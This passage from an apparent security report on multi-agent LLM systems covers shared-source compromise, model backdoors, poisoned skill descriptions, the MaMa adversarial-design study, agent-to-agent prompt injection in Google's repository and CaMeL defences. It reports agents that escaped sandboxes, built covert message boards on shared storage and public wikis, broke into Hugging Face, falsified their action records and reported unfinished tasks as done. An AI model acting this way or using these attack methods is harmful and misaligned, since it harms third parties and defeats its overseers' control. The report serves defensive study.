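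Even an isolated OpenClaw child, which starts with a clean conversation, loads the instruction files in its workspace, so an infected AGENTS.md still reaches it. OpenClaw gives the child its task in a separately marked message and treats tasks in a copied history as background. These labels should help a model tell its own task from its parent's, but they do not enforce the distinction.

An operator who wants narrow roles can now approximate the registry fairly closely by configuring each agent separately with its own tools and listing which agents a parent may create. By default, a parent may create only copies of its own agent, and a child keeps command-line access if its parent had it.

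Credentials are the largest remaining gap. OpenClaw looks up a child's logins by the agent the child belongs to and always adds the shared logins as a fallback. According to OpenClaw, no setting isolates an agent from the shared logins. If the example company stored its web server's password there, every child of every agent, including the Researcher, could fall back on it. To prevent this, the company would have to keep the password out of the shared store and give it only to the Deployer.

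## Mid-2026: many agents built from one compromised source

Agents that have never communicated can fail together if the same template, skill, language model or design agent was used to build them all. Inherited hostile text, by contrast, passes from parent to child, and a worm spreads through messages between agents. Suppose a software firm turns the example company's price comparison into a product and sells it to 20 small companies, each of which runs its own Planner, Researcher, Mailer and Deployer. The 20 Deployers share no files and exchange no messages, but they all have the same instructions, which the firm's design agent wrote once.

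*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the joint failure of agents built on the same or similar language models. It distinguishes this from errors that spread between agents, because the cause is the system's specification rather than the agents' interactions.

### A compiler that corrupts what it builds

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by one of the creators of Unix, is the classic account of a corrupted source. It explains how to hide a back door in a compiler so that nobody can find it by reading source code.

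1. He changed the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password known to him. The login program's source code stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the change.
2. He added another change, which takes effect when the compiler compiles a new version of itself and inserts both changes again.
3. After compiling this source and installing the result as the official compiler, he could delete both changes from the source.

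From then on, clean source code produces a corrupted compiler, which produces a corrupted login program. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects a user from untrusted code. He credited the idea to an Air Force review of an earlier operating system, Multics.

The firm's design agent is in the compiler's position. An attacker who corrupts it once reaches every system it builds, and rereading the firm's request to the agent would not reveal the corruption. But the Deployers' instructions are plain text, so the firm can read them before it sells anything. Thompson's warning applies more closely to the underlying language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Scanners for hidden behaviour miss some cases. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one from Microsoft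 that detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

The analogy also fails because Thompson's compiler reproduces itself, while the firm's design agent writes Deployers but not its own successor. Replacing the agent therefore protects future customers, though the 20 existing systems keep the flaw. An agent that rewrites its own code is closer to Thompson's compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studies attacks on such agents through poisoned benchmarks, the sets of tasks used to test them. It notes that Claude Code writes much of the code for its own later versions, though people review that code.

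Unlike a compiler, a language model also doesn't give the same output every time. A hijacked design agent might therefore put the flaw in only some of its products, which would limit the damage. Programmers can check a suspect compiler by rebuilding it with the help of an unrelated one and comparing the results bit by bit. This check wouldn't work for design agents, because even two uncompromised ones would write different Deployers.

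### The arithmetic of a shared source

Suppose first that each company built its Deployer separately and that an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of compromising each one, independently of the others. The chance that he compromises all 20 is

0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

If all 20 agents come from one template, an attacker with a 1 per cent chance of compromising the template has a 1 per cent chance of compromising all 20.

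The average number of compromised Deployers is 0.2 whether or not the 20 Deployers share a template. Sharing one lowers the chance that at least one Deployer is compromised from 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰) to 1 per cent. It is therefore the better choice if a single compromise would be disastrous, for example because every Deployer holds the same secret. It is worse if the damage grows faster than the number of victims, or if the agents are supposed to check one another. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of compromising each of three independent checkers wins a majority vote about 0.03 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if all three are copies of one checker.

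Most real systems have both kinds of risk. Let c be the chance that the attacker compromises the shared source and p his chance of compromising each agent separately when the source is clean. For n agents,

P(all compromised) = c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

With c at 0.1 per cent and p at 1 per cent, the risk is about 0.1 per cent whether there are three agents or 20. Adding agents beyond the first few barely lowers the risk, and reducing it much further requires a safer source.

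### Agents that design agent systems

Until 2024, people wrote most agent systems by hand. That year, Hu, Lu and Clune introduced a method in which a "meta-agent" proposes a design as code, tests it on sample tasks and stores it in an archive that informs the next proposal. Other researchers soon refined the search with AgentSquare, which assembles designs from standard modules, and AFlow, which uses a tree search to decide which earlier design to improve. According to *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026), all of this work optimised performance and left the safety of the resulting systems largely unexplored.

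MaMa, which they published in February 2026, adds an opponent. They define an agent system as a = (A, T, G), where A is the set of agents, T the tools and G the graph of which agents can communicate. A Meta-Agent proposes a system, and a Meta-Adversary then looks for the attack that makes it least safe. The Meta-Adversary may rewrite the instructions of up to ε agents but may not change T or G. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds as well as it can. The Meta-Agent looks for the system that maximises

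E[ q(τ) + η·s(τ′) ],

where q(τ) is the quality of a normal run, s(τ′) the safety of a run under the strongest attack, and η the weight given to safety.

In practice, language models search for approximate answers. In each of 25 rounds, the Meta-Agent takes a design from its archive and makes a small change, such as adding an agent. The Meta-Adversary tries 25 attacks and reports the five most damaging, which the Meta-Agent uses to improve the design. The Meta-Agent ran on GPT-5.1 and the agents inside the systems ran on Llama 3.3 70B. The Meta-Adversary ran on Qwen3 32B because other models refused.

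Nöther and colleagues tested MaMa in four environments from their own benchmark, BAD-ACTS, and two from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. A language model scored safety from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest. The table covers the BAD-ACTS environments. "Initial" is a hand-written system with limited tools and a tool filter. Each safety score averages the five worst runs or strongest attacks. In the targeted attacks, the experimenters chose the harmful action in advance and used fixed rules to decide whether it had happened.

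| Environment | Initial, no attack | Initial, attacked | MaMa's design, attacked | Targeted attacks that succeeded, initial and MaMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 | 56% and 17% |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 | 39% and 15% |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 | 9% and 5% |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 | 47% and 25% |

In two environments, MaMa's design was about as safe under attack as the initial system was when not under attack. The quality of normal work stayed level in travel planning and rose in the other three environments. The best designs often required three agents for any risky action, with one to order it, another to prepare it and a third to approve it. They also resisted injections through tools, though in code generation a simpler defence did slightly better (7.9 per cent of attacks succeeded, against 9.7 per cent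 for MaMa).

The safety scores agreed well with the researchers' own scores on 50 runs, and the results of the targeted attacks did not depend on a language model's judgement. The test's weaker point is its attacker, a mid-sized model with 25 attempts per design. A more capable attacker might find something worse. Designing against more hijacked agents at once also lowered quality. The personal assistant's quality fell from 3.4 to 1.5 when the Meta-Adversary could rewrite three agents instead of one.

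MaMa does not address a corrupted designer. The Meta-Agent writes the approval tools and decides which agents may communicate, and the rules of the game protect both from attack. A hijacked Meta-Agent could write an approval tool with a hidden exception and still receive a high safety score, because the Meta-Adversary cannot edit tools and might never trigger the exception. An attacker could instead target the test tasks or the judge, which also influence the choice of design.

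The designs also rely on most of the agents staying honest. Most designs remained safe with up to three hijacked agents, but safety dropped steeply once the attacker controlled more than half of the agents. In the main experiments, every agent ran on the same Llama model, so a flaw in that model could simultaneously compromise the agent that orders an action, the one that prepares it and the one that approves it.

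### A model with a hidden plan

Such a flaw could be a backdoor, a behaviour that someone trains into a model and that stays off until a trigger appears. Most earlier backdoors for agents acted within one session. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, built one that spans several. Their attacker fine-tunes an open model (trains it further on his own examples) and publishes it for others to download. After supplying the trigger once, he does nothing more.

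They describe the backdoor as a Mealy machine, a standard model of a device whose next step depends on its current state and its input:

(s, σ) ↦ (δ(s, σ), λ(s, σ)).

Here s is the stage the attack has reached, σ is what the agent finds in the current session (such as which tools it has), δ is the next stage and λ is the action. In the main experiment, the agent never had both file and network access in the same session. After the trigger, it noted the stage in its persistent memory. In a later session with file access, it copied the target information into memory, and in another with network access, it sent the information out. It waited during sessions that lacked the tool it needed.

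The complete plan succeeded in 72 to 95 per cent of trials on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in the LangChain framework, and in 85 per cent of trials on both models tested in OpenClaw. Without the trigger, the LangChain agents took some step of the plan in at most 7.3 per cent of trials on average, and almost never took the last one. The experimenters taught each step separately. When they left out the training for one step, that step always failed while the others mostly kept working. This shows that the model had learned a set of local rules, which its memory joined together.

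An operator who applies the Rule of Two to each session separately would consider this agent safe, since no single session combines private files with a way to send them out. But the memory carries the data from one session to the other, much as the Planner carries text from one child to another. The attack also leaves its notes in the memory, where an owner can look for them. Dai and colleagues recommend auditing what agents do across sessions, but they did not test this.

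They tested single agents under controlled conditions, not a fleet, and put the trigger, a random five-character string, in the user's first request. If all 20 companies downloaded the model and the trigger reached each one, a success rate of 85 per cent would mean 17 completed attacks on average. If the results were independent, the chance that all 20 attacks succeeded would be only 0.85²⁰, or about 4 per cent, even though every agent was compromised.

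The attacker might not need to control a whole training run. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is far simpler than carrying out a plan in several stages.

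### A skill that wins on its description

A skill is an easier shared source to tamper with because anyone can publish one. *MetaCascade* (Wen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent picks the attacker's skill from an open registry, a step the AgentWorm trials skipped.

The attacker downloads an existing skill, rewrites only its metadata, the short description agents use to choose a skill, and uploads the copy. A small model writes several descriptions, tests them in mock competitions against equivalent skills, and revises the best one based on the tasks where that description lost. In the test, a search tool offered each agent the five most relevant skills, and the agent chose one.

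Across 7,690 tasks from four skill collections, Hermes and OpenClaw agents running on GPT-5.4 chose the attacker's skill 74 per cent of the time. Four defences, which scanned skills or reordered the search results, lowered this to 63 per cent on average. The best earlier attack reached 39 per cent without defences. Any competent copy would probably be chosen some of the time, since agents chose the skill from another earlier attack in about 27 per cent of tasks, even though that attack was designed only to hide its payload in a skill, not to get the skill chosen.

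Wen and colleagues counted a success when the agent chose the skill and did not measure what happened afterwards. Multiplying 74 per cent by AgentWorm's 82 per cent for skills would be wrong, because the models, skills and conditions differ. Malicious skills also exist outside the laboratory. A survey of 98,380 public skills, cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, confirmed 157 malicious ones and attributed 54 per cent of them to a single actor. The registries removed all 157.

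If the firm's design agent chooses a skill for the template, one bad choice reaches all 20 customers. Letting each customer's Planner choose would help less than the earlier arithmetic suggests. At the average rate, about 15 of the 20 Planners would still choose the attacker's skill, because they would all read the same persuasive description.

### The "Order 66" scenario

In the fictional world of *Star Wars*, clone soldiers carry a hidden implant, and a short order, Order 66, makes them attack their commanders. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, by Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, asks what it would take for a fleet of agents to fail in this way. Matsuoka ran no experiments. He combined other people's findings into a list of conditions that must all hold:

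- an agent contains a hidden rule (I), which survives until someone needs it (D);
- a trigger activates the rule (T);
- the agent has the authority to act (A) on a target that matters (W);
- the owner's containment and recovery fail (U).

The rule must also reach enough agents. It may arrive with a product at its release (R_I) or get into the agents' memory or settings afterwards (R_S), and in both cases the trigger must then reach them too (R_T). Otherwise it may spread from agent to agent like a worm (R_P). The whole scenario is

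I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U ∧ [ (R_I ∧ R_T) ∨ (R_S ∧ R_T) ∨ R_P ].

Only the worm requires agents to communicate with one another. According to the formula, preventing any one of the first six conditions is enough to stop the scenario. An operator who can't do that must block every route, either by stopping both triggers and worms or by securing all three of releases, later changes and messages between agents. Checking the template before its release, as the software firm might, blocks only one of the three routes.

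These results follow directly from the definitions, so their value depends on the list of conditions. Matsuoka treats each condition as true or false and gives no probabilities. He points out that I, D and T are hard to rule out because someone would have to recognise a malicious rule in text or in a model, whereas ordinary software can limit authority and protect backups. His list also omits simpler shared failures. If the template mistakenly gave every Deployer too much access, all 20 could delete files without a hidden rule or a trigger.

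Matsuoka notes that the evidence shows each step is feasible, but not that anyone has completed the chain or that the measured success rates would hold when the steps are joined. He found no public case of the full scenario up to 5 August 2026. The nearest case for a shared release was in July 2025, when an attacker used an access token with excessive rights to insert a destructive instruction into the official Amazon Q extension for a popular code editor. AWS distributed it to users in version 1.84.0, but a syntax error prevented the malicious code from running, and nothing was deleted.

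### Whether different models and templates help

The obvious remedy is to build the agents from different sources, which makes a total compromise less likely but a partial one more likely. If the firm used two unrelated templates for ten customers each, and the attacker had an independent 1 per cent chance against each template, his chance of compromising all 20 Deployers would fall from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but his chance of compromising at least ten would double to about 2 per cent. With four templates for five customers each, he would have a 3.9 per cent chance of compromising at least five Deployers and a one in 100 million chance of compromising all 20.

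This calculation assumes independence, which engineers have overestimated before. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote separate versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by coding agents on 23 models and also found many shared failures.

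Language models from different companies make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree with one another more than with the correct answers, especially if they are large or come from the same company. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, two strong models from different companies can be more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. Counting suppliers may therefore overstate a system's diversity, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns.

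Most of these studies concern unintended errors, and attacks may transfer between models more or less easily than errors do. A backdoor trained into one model is absent from an unrelated one, so mixing models should help a good deal against Dai and colleagues' attack, but it may not help if both models derive from the same parent model. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that a large model's exploitable defects can pass to every smaller model trained on its outputs, and proposes measuring diversity by how much models differ in the attacks that work on them.

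Mixing models gives little protection against a skill with a persuasive description. Wen and colleagues reused their descriptions unchanged on GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5, and the agents chose the attacker's skill in 60 to 86 per cent of tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack that succeeds against one of the firm's two templates also succeeds against the other 60 per cent of the time. The chance of losing all 20 Deployers is then 0.6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single template and 0.01 per cent for two templates that fail independently.

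Using different models can also make the average agent easier to compromise. Schneier on Security quotes attack success rates for fifteen attempts. At those rates, an attacker would compromise an average of 0.4 of 20 agents if they all ran on Claude Opus 5, but 4.6 if half of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna instead. A company should therefore mix only models that resist attacks about equally well. That leaves few to choose from, and those few may be the most alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes making models less correlated without losing capability as an open question.

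Adding a component that contains no language model is a cheaper way to diversify. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system whose 21 portfolio agents might all share one model, which would turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". It recommends mixing models and adding conventional programs whose results don't depend on any of them. For the price comparison, such a program could block any price that had changed by more than, say, half since the previous week. It would miss small falsifications, but no prompt or model backdoor could make it ignore the rule.

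Separate designs also cost money to make and maintain. MaMa took two to five days per environment on a server with two high-end graphics processors, plus $72.15 for access to OpenAI's models across the experiments. A large firm could afford to repeat the search for each of 20 customers, but all 20 runs would share any flaw in the Meta-Agent, and the firm would have 20 designs to test and repair. With a shared template, it can correct one file and send it to everyone, as AWS did when it replaced the tampered extension with version 1.85.0.

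## 2026: incidents in fleets of agents

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into another company's servers, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Nearly all of them ran on the same model, and a shared model can make a whole fleet fail at once. They also shared file storage, and most of what went wrong passed through it. In two staged studies earlier that year, agents had already exceeded their authority, but under conditions that made this likely.

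### Two staged studies

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, persistent memory and access to a chat server. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with them, some as ordinary users and some as attackers. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices to one another. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when it had not.

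The agents' tools made such failures easier. Every agent had an unrestricted command line, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. One agent, in a dispute about keeping something confidential, had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. It might have removed just one message if it had been able to delete emails, and it probably could not have disabled the client without a command line.

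The study is poor evidence that agents misbehave without provocation. Shapira and colleagues encouraged the researchers to break the agents, and people initiated most of what the agents did. The agents rarely acted on their own, even when told to. Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples, so they report no success rates. Some of the attacks they describe failed, such as a request for help with forging emails.

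In March, the security company Irregular reported a test in which agents given routine tasks in a simulated company exceeded their authority, with no attacker involved. Irregular's prompts and tools encouraged this, so the test is weak evidence of how often agents would do the same in an ordinary office.

### How isolated agents began to communicate

The July incident began in a test called ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string, the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, each agent ran in its own sandbox without direct internet access. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal store running a product called Artifactory. Many runs shared the same credential for the store, and agents could both read from the store and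 write to it.

Agents first used the store to communicate in May, during training. On 12 May, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own. They used the credential that OpenAI had given them and did not need a security flaw. By 26 May, partly by using information in the notes, agents had found a flaw in the store that let them reach the internet.

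In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the store. An alert on 27 June led OpenAI's responders to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the store failed under the load. OpenAI took it offline, replaced it with an empty one, removed the shared credential from new runs, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were communicating again, now by writing messages as folder names, which any other agent could list.

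OpenAI attributes the quick return to having trained the main model during the weeks when the first message board existed. It found cases in training where agents used improvised channels and the training reinforced this behaviour. If this is right, emptying the store removed the messages but not the agents' tendency to write them. The explanation is based on OpenAI's own review of the reasoning text its models write before they act, and no outsider has confirmed it.

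The size of the fleet also made rare behaviour likely. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 20,000 and that each had a one in 10,000 chance of leaving a message for others. The chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 per cent.

The other agents then only had to find the message, which is easier than thinking of the idea.

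### What spread through the store

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing the exchange, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which both study AI safety, and they took no payment from OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The table gives examples from both reports.

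| What spread | Example | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A key to Hugging Face's production systems | An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took it from the board and read protected data with it |
| Methods | A dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return their own files | Hundreds of agents turned to the attack after one of them posted it |
| Tools | A program that falsified an agent's record of its actions | About 7 per cent of the agents studied used it, in small tests |
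| Assignments | Orders from one coordinating agent | 9 of 30 agents in a sample had received one, directly or through others |
| Conventions | Folders that served as mailboxes | About 19,500 messages |

A practice could spread among the agents without anyone ordering it, as happened with mailboxes. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. Some hours later, another agent set up its own and told the others how to leave messages there. A third mailbox followed, and within about seven minutes another agent had looked at it and copied it.

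The coordinating agent got its knowledge from the agent that started the main board. That earlier agent was running low on budget when the coordinator, a newcomer with the same task and far more budget, asked for its notes. The earlier agent posted them, and the coordinator went on to send about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. This resembles a parent agent passing its memory to a child, except that OpenAI had started both agents and the coordinator chose to ask.

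The store could also connect agents that never ran at the same time. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in it. They used these to regain administrator rights, although OpenAI had given them only a task and access to the store.

### From the message board to Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack on it went as follows.

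1. On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face on the public internet and posted them to the board.
2. Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose internal files, including credentials. Another agent reproduced this and posted the method.
3. That afternoon, a third agent managed to run its own code on the servers, and others joined in to extend the access.
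4. By early on 12 July, agents had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, including over 90 per cent of the 533 active on the board at the height of the attack. Both figures cover only agents that had already found the board, a small minority of those OpenAI had launched. Most of the agents that had found it had also received tasks they could not solve. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times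 as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The two reports differ on why the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for ready-made solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Their account fits the events better, because the agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the flag for any task and had little need to steal answers. The agents expected the scorer to read their records and reject any flag they had not earned in the intended way, so they did not rely on the flags they could calculate. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have passed the test without attacking anyone.

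### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read them all, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. The same model ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The team caught a number of errors in the model's work and warns that it may have described the agents too charitably or even misled the team. They estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board for the period. The falsified actions they found were obvious tests, but they cannot rule out having missed subtler ones.

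The investigators also did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or what happened after 13 July. They could not run new experiments on the main model. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

It is also unclear how far the incident applies to agents that companies use. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the main model was a prototype trained to be persistent. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software of its commercial coding product could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure to less than 1 per cent of the earlier rate. An outside test would be more convincing, and even a low rate may matter in a fleet of thousands of agents.

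OpenAI launched these agents and gave each its model, tools and task. The published findings do not show that any of the agents created another or changed another's configuration. They influenced one another through messages. Some messages were orders, and some agents pressed others hard to give up their own tasks for the group's experiments. An order did not change the receiving agent's permissions, though the agent also had any credentials it had read on the board.

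One agent came closer to changing another system's set-up. It put an altered copy of a test program in the store under the name of a trusted one, so that OpenAI's software might load the wrong version. The agent was trying to make its own task easier, not to reconfigure another agent, and OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the altered copy.

### Message boards on public websites

OpenAI's agents had also used strangers' websites. On 4 September, Reuters reported that two researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the non-profit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone could edit. OpenAI told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names that the agents chose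 for themselves. Neither figure shows how many agents took part, since one agent could use several names.

According to Willison's timeline, the first posts appeared on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. About 13,000 edits followed in the week from 16 June. When the moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents created backup copies whose names began with ZZZ, and one posted a notice telling others where to look. The edits stopped on 22 June but resumed briefly at the start of July.

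The posts included test answers and ways for agents to escape their sandboxes. Ars Technica thinks the agents were probably taking a test of their hacking abilities. But some investigators identified related posts on other sites by their obscure questions about demographics, such as cancer rates in Iowa, so at least some of the agents probably had different tasks.

Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the activity on 5 September, weeks after its officials had learned of it. Four days later, Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reported that six individuals or groups had searched for similar messages elsewhere. Their counts differed, and Reuters could not verify every claim, but all those it spoke to had found more than ten further sites. Reuters judged the behaviour closer to spam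 than to hacking. OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face incident.

A public wiki is a less secure place for such a board than an internal store. OpenAI could disconnect the store, but it could not delete pages from someone else's site. A stranger could also have posted instructions on the wiki, and an agent would have had little reason to distrust them more than its peers' instructions. Agents on the internal board had a similar problem when one of them accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents then began to publish keys for signing messages, but one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

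### Google's two agents

A different sort of case, reported in August headlines as one AI agent recruiting another, had a person behind every step. Lisichkin (2026), a researcher at the firm Pillar Security, explains in *I'll Just Call You* that he wrote the hostile instructions himself and tried them on a copy of the system. *«Агент против агента»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, called it the world's first "agent recruits agent" attack.

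The flaw was in the public repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents. Google ran one agent there that sorted code changes proposed by the public, and another that only the project's trusted members could start.

1. An outsider proposes a change and hides an instruction in the description.
2. The sorting agent reads the description and posts a comment that mentions the second agent.
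3. The comment comes from an account with the status of a trusted collaborator, so the second agent starts and takes the comment as its prompt.

Google's check covered the account that posted the comment but not where the request came from. This made the sorting agent a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Either agent might have passed a separate review, because the sorting agent could only comment and label, and the other accepted orders only from trusted accounts.

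In Lisichkin's copy, the second agent started as he had predicted, and he could obtain an access token from it. With the token, an attacker could edit other people's comments and make it look as though a reviewer had approved a malicious change. The attacker could not add the change to the software, because a maintainer had to do that by hand. For this reason Google paid no reward, but it acknowledged the report and fixed the flaw.

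Pillar Security calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The flaw was in a real system, and other researchers had already made Google's own sorting agent post a harmless marker. But Lisichkin demonstrated the step from one agent to the other only in his copy, and he does not report that anyone used it against Google.

Within days of Lisichkin's discovery, Google added two more agents with the same weakness to the repository. One analysed problem reports from the public, and its comments could start the other, which wrote code and held long-lived credentials. Lisichkin demonstrated how an attacker could steal one of these credentials, though he could not tell from outside how much access it gave. He reported both pairs of agents to Google. A rule about which agents may start which others would have covered both pairs.

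### What changes in the threat model

The example company's threat model already includes a single agent that misbehaves with no outsider involved. In the Hugging Face incident, many agents did this together. Wijk and colleagues judge that some of what the group achieved was probably beyond even a long-running agent of similar ability working alone.

Behaviour can also spread between agents without an injected payload. AgentWorm, a laboratory result, requires a text that tells each agent to store and repeat it. On OpenAI's message board, an agent could post a working credential without being told to, and another agent with the same unsolved problem had a reason to use it. A filter that looks for hostile commands would probably let such a message through. OpenAI counts messages from peers among the causes that drew agents away from their tasks, so these messages differ from prompt injection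 more in origin and intent than in effect.

Isolating agents by session is weak if the sessions share storage. Even if each agent has its own sandbox and context, any agent can pass information to any other through a store they can all read and write. With 1,200 agents, one shared store creates 1,438,800 possible one-way channels (1,200 × 1,199) where the operator intended none. Restarting an agent clears its context but not the store.

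The reach formula covers only writes to configuration, so it would have missed these channels. As an illustration, let write(s) be the agents that can write to a store s, and read(s) those that can read it. Then the agents that a can influence through storage are

I(a) = ⋃ read(s), over every store s with a ∈ write(s).

In the company's design, every message passes through the Planner. Suppose that all four agents also share a software package store that they can write to. The Researcher can then leave text there that the Deployer finds when it looks for a package. I(Researcher) therefore includes the Deployer, and the Planner's check on messages would not cover that text. The table of trust boundaries needs a row for every such store, including public websites that more than one agent can edit.

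When an operator lists the shared stores, who can write to and read each one matters more than its purpose. The store at OpenAI was there to supply packages, but agents found a way to communicate even in the names of folders. Agents do need shared stores to work, and most will probably never use them in this way.

### Attacks that spread through agent creation

As of early October 2026, no confirmed attack outside the laboratory seems to have spread by having agents create other agents. OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, but the intrusion spread among agents that OpenAI had already started. The same appears to be true of the activity on the wikis.

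Of these cases, the one in Google's repository most closely resembled one agent creating another. The sorting agent's comment would start a new run of the second agent and give it its task, which is part of a parent agent's role. But Google's own files set the second agent's tools, permissions and credentials. The researcher who reported the whole attack route is the only person known to have tried it.

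The absence of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring. Anyone could see the edits on DseWiki from late May, but they became public knowledge only in September, after two outsiders went looking for them. If a parent agent passed a hostile instruction to its children inside a company's own systems, there would be no public page for outsiders to find.

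## Late 2026: defences for the whole system

Most attacks on agent factories succeeded because a language model had to decide whether a text was an instruction and got it wrong. CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents any model that has read untrusted text from making this decision. It was designed for a single agent, and by October 2026 researchers had shown that its guarantee fails when several agents protected by it work together. Other proposals cover what agents may do with their credentials, who may change their settings, and how an owner recovers after an attack.

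### How CaMeL protects one agent

CaMeL builds on Willison's idea of splitting an agent between two language models. Suppose one agent did the whole price comparison. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, the split would work like this.

1. A planning model reads the owner's request but no web pages. It writes a short program: fetch the suppliers' pages, extract the prices, build a table, and send it to the buyers.
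2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. To extract a price, the interpreter gives the page to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer becomes the value of a variable, and the planning model never sees it.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

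A page containing an instruction to email the table to a competitor can make the quarantined model return a wrong price, but it can't add a step to the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the split alone does not protect the data. If the program took the buyers' addresses from a web page, only a policy could stop the table from going to the wrong person. A policy based on sources and readers can't detect whether a supplier's price is true.

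Two tests of simplified versions of CaMeL gave opposite results. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), a planner and a separate reader on a small Llama model leaked no secrets, whereas SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injections, leaked them in 32.5 per cent of cases. *INFUSE* (2026) kept the ordinary agent loop and checked each command against rules derived from the user's request. Across five models, each tested on 200 combinations of attack and task, the check did not measurably reduce successful attacks. The model in that test still read the hostile text and chose the commands, so separating the planner from the reader probably provides most of the protection. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to its own adaptation of CaMeL.

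### Three protected agents and one injection

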